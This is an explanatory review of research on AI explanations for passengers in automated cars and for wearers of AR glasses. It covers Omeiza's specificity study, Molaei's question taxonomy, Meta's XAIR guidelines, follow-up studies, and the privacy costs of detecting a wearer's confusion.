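*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), an earlier paper by Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, reports only the vague ride and the one with 5% errors. The participants and averages match those in the later paper, so both apparently describe the same experiment. The earlier paper found that detailed explanations significantly increased passengers' wish to take over the driving. The researchers suggest that people who understood the car's reasoning could compare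 it with what they would have done.

The detailed sentences began as a statistical explanation. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of tests, predicted the car's next action from the objects around it. A program traced the tests that led to the prediction, scored the importance of each feature used in them, and kept those that scored above a threshold. It put these features into a template to form sentences such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." If the tree predicted the wrong action, fixed rules produced the sentence from the simulator's records instead. The researchers then adjusted some of the wording and timing by hand.

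However, the tree only predicted an action that the simulator had already determined, so a sentence could correctly describe why the tree predicted a stop without describing what made the car stop.

### When vague explanations hide faults

Vague explanations may spare passengers who can't take over from worrying about harmless errors, but they also hide how often the car makes them. One participant felt less anxious when the car used general words, because its explanations were then correct. Those words would have sounded just as correct if the car had confused pedestrians with cyclists half the time. Passengers who became anxious when they heard such errors were reacting sensibly to evidence that the car often misread the street. Omeiza and colleagues point out that in more complicated traffic, even small errors of this kind could lead to poor driving decisions, because road users move differently.

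A car could instead match the level of detail to its confidence. Suppose it estimates a 55% chance that the figure ahead is a pedestrian, a 42% chance that it is a cyclist and a 3% chance that it is something else. "Stopping for someone crossing" would have a 97% chance of being right, compared with 55% for "Stopping for a pedestrian", and would explain the stop just as well. Merlin's users asked for something similar when they said they would prefer "some kind of wren" to a doubtful guess.

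The car would still need to record the exact probabilities so that developers and accident investigators could see how often it was unsure. Passengers would hear a vague sentence only when the car was unsure. A car that was confident but wrong would still give a detailed, incorrect description, but the detail would be useful because an alert passenger could notice the mistake and report it.

### What passengers ask

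A short message can't answer every question a passenger might have. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 people six half-minute videos, supposedly from an automated car. Two showed crashes, two showed near crashes and two showed ordinary driving. After each video, participants could type questions to the car, and a researcher secretly wrote the answers. The participants asked more than 300 questions.

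| Purpose | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring trust after a problem | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| Learning what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| Checking a guess about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Challenging a decision | 18.5% | "What took so long for you to stop...?" |
| Learning about the situation and the car's condition | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |

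A heat map would answer few of these questions. Some need only a map or a sensor check, while the question about rain requires a comparison with how the car would have braked on a dry road. People asked an average of three or four follow-up questions for each main one. One participant asked why the car had moved into the center lane and learned that it was avoiding a vehicle behind. The participant then asked whether that vehicle had been too close, whether it had hit the car, and whether the right lane would have been better.

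The shares would probably be different on ordinary rides, because most of the videos showed a crash or a near crash. The recordings also came from human drivers, including one who had been rummaging in the glove compartment, so some of the challenges may have been reactions to mistakes that an automated car would be unlikely to make.

In a second experiment, Molaei and colleagues tested whether answers to such questions help people understand what happened. The 83 participants watched only crashes and near crashes. One group received no explanation, a second read a written account of each event, a third could ask questions of a language model that had the same information, and a fourth had both. Everyone then took a quiz about the events.

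| Explanation | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Questions only | 58.3 |
| Written account | 65.1 |
| Written account and questions | 65.1 |

The written account significantly improved people's scores, but the chance to ask questions did not, either on its own or when added to the account. People who could only ask questions probably missed important facts because they didn't know what to ask about. Only 42% of their questions were about the event in the video.

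The quiz and the written account drew on the same expert notes, which gave the account an advantage. The account was also a full paragraph that people read after the event, much longer than anything a car could usefully announce while braking. The experiment supports giving passengers the main facts without waiting for them to ask, but it doesn't show how brief the message can be.

Being able to ask questions may also have helped people learn about automated cars in general. On a test of this knowledge, people who had both the account and the chance to ask scored a median of 68, compared with 64 for those who had no explanation, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The language model, a now very old version of GPT-3, answered 95% of questions about the events correctly. On other questions, it was right only 61% of the time in the group without the account and 48% in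 the group with it. A newer model would probably do better, but it would still need reliable information about the particular car.

A passenger's question can also contain a mistake. Atakishiyev and colleagues asked LLaVA, an older AI model that can interpret images, about five driving scenes. It seemed to explain the car's actions correctly when the questions were straightforward, but it failed when they had a false premise, such as asking why a car was turning left when it was actually turning right. The passenger who looked up from the phone might see only the parked van and ask, "Why did you brake for that van?" A useful answer would correct the mistake: "I braked for a pedestrian who stepped out from behind it."

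## Augmented-reality glasses: choosing timing, content and medium

An automated car gives explanations only during a ride, but people could wear augmented-reality (AR) glasses all day. These glasses display text and images over the wearer's view. They might suggest a recipe when the wearer opens the fridge and a podcast on the drive to work, and each suggestion may need a different explanation or none.

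In 2023, Meta researchers published *XAIR*, a set of eight guidelines to help designers decide when to explain an AI's output, what to explain and how to present it. They drew on more than 100 papers, a survey of 506 people and three workshops with 12 experts. The researchers had in mind future glasses that offer help unprompted. Such glasses are still uncommon, since most AI systems respond only to explicit requests, according to *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026).

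### A survey of five imagined scenes

The people in the survey saw pictures and descriptions of five moments in a weekday. The glasses suggested music for brushing teeth, a podcast for the drive to work, music for a workout, a recipe for dinner and an extra spice for the dish.

Most participants (89.7%) wanted explanations to be available. Only 13.8% wanted them all the time or frequently, while 63.4% wanted them only when the context called for them. In interviews with 20 participants, people mainly needed explanations when a suggestion was new to them or seemed odd.

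Participants also chose the kinds of explanation they would find useful. These four were the most popular:

| Content | Chosen by | Example for a podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Data used, or details of the result | 41.5% | "This is based on your listening history and your usual drive." |
| How the system works | 37.1% | "The glasses detect that you are driving to work and look for topics you like." |
| Why it made this suggestion | 31.6% | "The topic interests you, and the episode is as long as your drive." |
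| How certain it is | 30.6% | "85% of people with similar interests liked it." |

Nearly half of participants (48.3%) thought a detailed explanation with several kinds of content would be useful. In scenes with a lot to look at, such as driving, participants favored sound over text and pictures by 40%.

The 89.7% figure probably overstates how many people would open an explanation, because imagined scenes encourage the "why-not mentality" that Deters and colleagues describe. The preference for sound while driving is more believable because it comes from comparing scenes, and a general tendency to say yes would affect all of them. People also know from experience that they can't read while they drive. But every scene involved a recommendation about music, podcasts or food, so the survey provides little evidence about other actions, such as muting someone's calls.

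### The decisions in order

Under the guidelines, glasses should have an explanation ready for every suggestion but show it only when the wearer asks, for instance by selecting an information button. They should show it automatically only if

the wearer has attention and time to spare AND (the wearer is surprised or confused OR the suggestion is unfamiliar OR the system is uncertain).

The paper's example of surprise is a reminder to take an umbrella on a sunny morning. An unfamiliar suggestion could be a song the wearer has never heard. The paper's example of uncertainty is glasses that mute notifications because they detect, with 80% confidence, that the wearer is working at a laptop. The attention condition can override all three, so a driver who gets an unfamiliar podcast suggestion still has to ask for the reason.

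The next decision is what to include. The researchers list seven kinds of content: the four in the table, similar examples, what would happen if something changed, and how to get a different result. Designers look up which kinds suit the system's goal, such as helping with a task or managing an error. They do the same for the wearer's goal, such as resolving confusion or checking reliability, and for the wearer's knowledge of AI. If S, U and K are the three resulting sets, the explanation can use

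S ∩ U ∩ K,

meaning only the kinds of content that appear in all three.

The explanation should be short, with an option to see more, and should normally begin with the reason for the suggestion. This order comes from the experts and earlier research, but the survey doesn't clearly support it, since more people chose information about data (41.5%) than reasons (31.6%).

The explanation should normally use the same medium as the suggestion, but the glasses should switch to speech if the wearer's eyes are busy and to text in a noisy place. Visual explanations should be mainly text, with pictures only if they are easy to understand. If the content fits naturally onto an object, the glasses should display it there, for example by circling diseased spots on a leaf. Otherwise they should show it in a separate window.

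Many current products can't follow all of this advice. *From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) describes some consumer glasses with a camera and speakers, and others with a simple display but no camera. Glasses without a display can't circle a leaf, and glasses without a camera can't detect what is in the fridge.

### One recipe suggestion, three explanations

The researchers asked designers to apply the guidelines to glasses that suggest a recipe when someone opens the fridge. The table is based on the resulting designs, but its wording is invented.

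| | Calm user | Confused user | User with busy hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Wants to check that a familiar omelet suits a new high-protein diet | Sees salmon recipes, but the fish is really steak | Has the same question as the calm user but is holding eggs and a pan |
| Trigger | Selects a button | None needed, the explanation appears automatically | Says "Why this one?" |
| Explanation | "This omelet has 35 grams of protein and uses your eggs and cheese." | "These recipes use salmon because this looks like salmon. If that's wrong, select it to change it." | "This omelet has 35 grams of protein and uses your eggs and cheese." |
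| Medium | Text in the recipe window | Text in the recipe window, with an outline around the steak | Text in the recipe window |

A user whose hands are busy has to ask differently but can still read, so the glasses can show the answer as text. If the user is watching a hot pan, the glasses should speak the answer instead.

The confused user in the researchers' scenario works in AI, so the explanation can include how to get a different result. For people who know little about AI, the guidelines allow only the four popular kinds of content, which don't include this. Applied strictly, the guidelines would remove "select it to change it" from a beginner's explanation, although that is the part the beginner can act on.

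The glasses in this scenario are moderately confident that they see salmon. If their confidence were low, the researchers would have them ask "Is this salmon or steak?" before suggesting anything. Asking makes sense when

(1 − p) × M > A,

where p is the chance that the glasses are right, M the cost of a mistaken suggestion and A the cost of the question. Suppose a wrong list of recipes wastes 20 seconds and a question takes 10. At 70% confidence, the expected loss from not asking is 6 seconds, so the glasses should make the suggestion and admit their doubt. At 40%, it is 12 seconds, so they should ask.

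None of these decisions makes an explanation faithful to how the system reached its suggestion. *XAIR* helps designers choose what kind of explanation to show, but not how to generate a correct one. For example, the omelet may contain 35 grams of protein, but if the system ranked recipes by cooking time, it didn't suggest the omelet because of the protein.

### Tests with designers and users

Ten designers and researchers from a technology company tested the guidelines. They spent ten minutes on each of two fridge scenarios using their own judgment, then another ten minutes revising their designs with the guidelines. Nine changed their designs and preferred the new versions. They rated the guidelines 74 out of 100 for usability, though six agreed that they had needed to learn a lot first.

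No comparison group revised its designs without the guidelines, so the extra time alone might explain the designers' improvements. The designers also judged their own work.

The researchers then built two of the designs for a HoloLens headset, and 12 people tried them in front of shelves of food. The suggestions were right in the first case, but in the second the researchers had made the headset mistake steak for salmon. People strongly preferred having explanations to having none, especially when the headset was wrong. They gave the system a usability score of 86 out of 100 in the first case and 80 in the second.

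This shows that people liked these explanations, but not that the guidelines lead to better ones than another method would, because the alternative had no explanations. The headset also didn't have to make any of the difficult judgments about the user. The researchers knew when the mistake would happen and had designed the explanation to appear then, so the test didn't show whether glasses can detect when someone is confused.

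### Later tests of timing and wording

Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) tested part of the timing rule in *Less or More*, a later study involving Meta researchers. They showed 44 people half-minute videos filmed from a wearer's point of view and asked them to imagine wearing the glasses. A simulated smartwatch beside each video then suggested an action, such as searching for a cooking video, which they could accept or dismiss.

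The explanations were either full sentences or four brief items with icons: the wearer's goal, activity, location and a relevant object. One version always showed the items. An adaptive version showed them automatically only when the system was unsure of its suggestion, and otherwise hid them behind a button. The table compares each version with no explanation.

| | Sentences, always shown | Brief items, always shown | Brief items, adaptive |
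|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to decide | 4.6 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted, in percentage points | −0.4 | +6.8 | +0.9 |
| Trust (1–7) | +0.41 | +0.45 | No significant change |
| Satisfaction with the AI (1–7) | +0.48 | +0.70 | No significant change |
| Understanding of the AI (1–7) | +1.11 | +1.03 | +0.83 |

Only the 6.8-point rise in acceptance was significant. With the adaptive version, people felt they understood the AI better, but they were less satisfied with the AI than when the items were always visible. In interviews, 30 participants complained that the interface took extra effort to use, though many also liked having control over it.

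These results count against hiding a short explanation behind a button. But the participants only had to watch and decide, so an always-visible explanation couldn't interrupt them, and interruption is the problem the guidelines try to avoid. The adaptive version also responded only to uncertainty, not to the other two automatic triggers, surprise and unfamiliar suggestions.

Higher acceptance isn't necessarily an improvement. The system had low confidence in half its suggestions, and the study doesn't report whether the additional ones people accepted were good. Wang and colleagues warn that the brief items may have produced superficial trust.

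The uncertainty trigger works only if the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In a check on 27 videos, the confidence that the language model stated had no significant relation to people's judgments of whether its suggestions were right (a correlation of 0.17). The researchers therefore had the model, GPT-4, answer five more times with some random variation and calculated

c = average of [ (c₀ + cᵢ) / 2 × sᵢ ],

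where c₀ is the confidence stated with the original answer, cᵢ the confidence stated with repeat i, and sᵢ the similarity between the two answers. If the model states 0.9 every time, the score is 0.9 when all the answers are identical but only 0.45 when the similarity is 0.5. This score had a correlation of 0.56 with people's judgments, which is useful but would still leave many mistakes unexplained.

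Language models can also replace the fixed templates that *XAIR* used for its explanations. *PILAR* (Kundu, Ahmed and Hoque, 2025) tested a language model against templates based on SHAP, counterfactuals and similar methods. The 16 participants pointed a phone at food and received recipe suggestions. They rated their trust in the language model's explanations at 4.48 out of 5, compared with 2.25 for the templates, and finished their tasks in 163 seconds with the language model and 310 with the templates.

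The time saved may have little to do with clearer wording. In one published example, the language model answered "Why this recipe recommended?" in 3 seconds, while the template system took 83. The ratings for transparency (4.16 and 3.31) are also hard to interpret, because an outside service selected the recipes and the language model received only the ingredients, the recipe and the user's diet and health goal. The model could give a plausible reason why the recipe suited the user, but it had no access to how the service had ranked it.

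### Heat maps on real objects

*Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the advice to rely mainly on words. It introduces a headset program that displays heat maps on the objects themselves. Someone looking for beans in a pantry sees red points on the parts of the scene that the AI associates with beans. In one example, points also appear on a similar-looking can of pet food.

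Most of the six people in the first test didn't want a language model to add text, because they thought it would clutter the view or invent problems. In a second test, 16 people compared the program with heat maps on flat, prerecorded pictures. They found the program more engaging but more work, with an average workload score of 8.02 compared with 6.19 for the heat maps. Trust did not differ significantly.

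All 22 participants had experience with AI, and their task was to inspect a detector's weaknesses, so the study gives little reason to show heat maps to everyday users. A cook would get more from a message like "This might be pet food. Check the label." than from a heat map. One participant likewise said that text could help people without a technical background.

### The privacy cost of detecting confusion

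Glasses may have to detect whether the wearer is confused and has attention to spare in order to explain a suggestion at the right moment. *XAIR* proposes detecting confusion from facial expressions and gaze, and mental effort from gaze or brain activity. A phone that shows an explanation only when the user taps for it doesn't need this information.

Even a fairly good confusion detector could trigger more unnecessary explanations than necessary ones. Suppose the glasses make 55 suggestions in a day and five of them confuse the wearer. If the detector flags four of these five and wrongly flags 10% of the other 50, it triggers nine explanations, five of them unnecessary. It also has to monitor the wearer's eyes and face throughout the day.

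Gaze can reveal much more than confusion. *Reading Recognition in the Wild* (2025), which describes how glasses can detect when someone is reading, notes that eye movements can reveal intentions, interests and emotional states. But gaze tracking can also reduce what else the glasses record. The same system needs only a patch covering 0.2% of the camera image, because the gaze data indicate where to look.

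*GazeMind* (2026) presents a system that estimates mental effort from gaze so that assistants can avoid interrupting people at demanding moments. The system can run on the device and store statistical summaries instead of raw eye movements. Its developers recognize that an employer could use the estimates to monitor workers' attention, and they call for consent, a way to opt out, and results that only the wearer can access. Even if the data stays on the device, the glasses still produce an estimate of the wearer's mental state that someone could demand to see.

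Zhang and colleagues say glasses should be designed to be as useful as possible while keeping privacy risk, delay, energy use, heat and social disruption each below a set maximum. Under this rule, better-timed explanations can't compensate for surveillance that pushes privacy risk above its maximum.

Designers can follow much of the timing rule without watching the wearer's face. The system can calculate its own uncertainty, and a record of past suggestions can show which ones are unfamiliar, although that record is personal data too. Designers can assume that a driver has little attention to spare. Only surprise is hard to detect this way, but a surprised wearer can ask "Why?"

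If the glasses rely on wearers to ask questions, people who misunderstand a suggestion may not realize that they should ask. The glasses could check whether they understood, but Liu, Li and Briskin (2026), in *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, point out that such questions can disrupt communication, while a person's actions may reveal too little to judge reliably what they understood. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) recommends letting wearers adjust how often the glasses take the initiative. Someone learning to cook might want detailed guidance at first and only occasional reminders later. The survey also warns against treating every dismissal as a permanent preference, since a person who closes an explanation while carrying a hot pan may want it the next day.

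Wearers may also want to know what the glasses sense. In one scene in *XAIR*, a woman chats with a neighbor about gardening, goes home, sees a plant-care reminder in her glasses and worries about her privacy. *XAIR* suggests explaining that the system scanned the plant and found spots on its leaves, which indicate an infection. This may be true, but it doesn't tell her whether the glasses also used her conversation. Adding "Your conversation was not used" would address her worry if that were true, but if the glasses did use it, the suggested explanation would leave out what she most needed to know.
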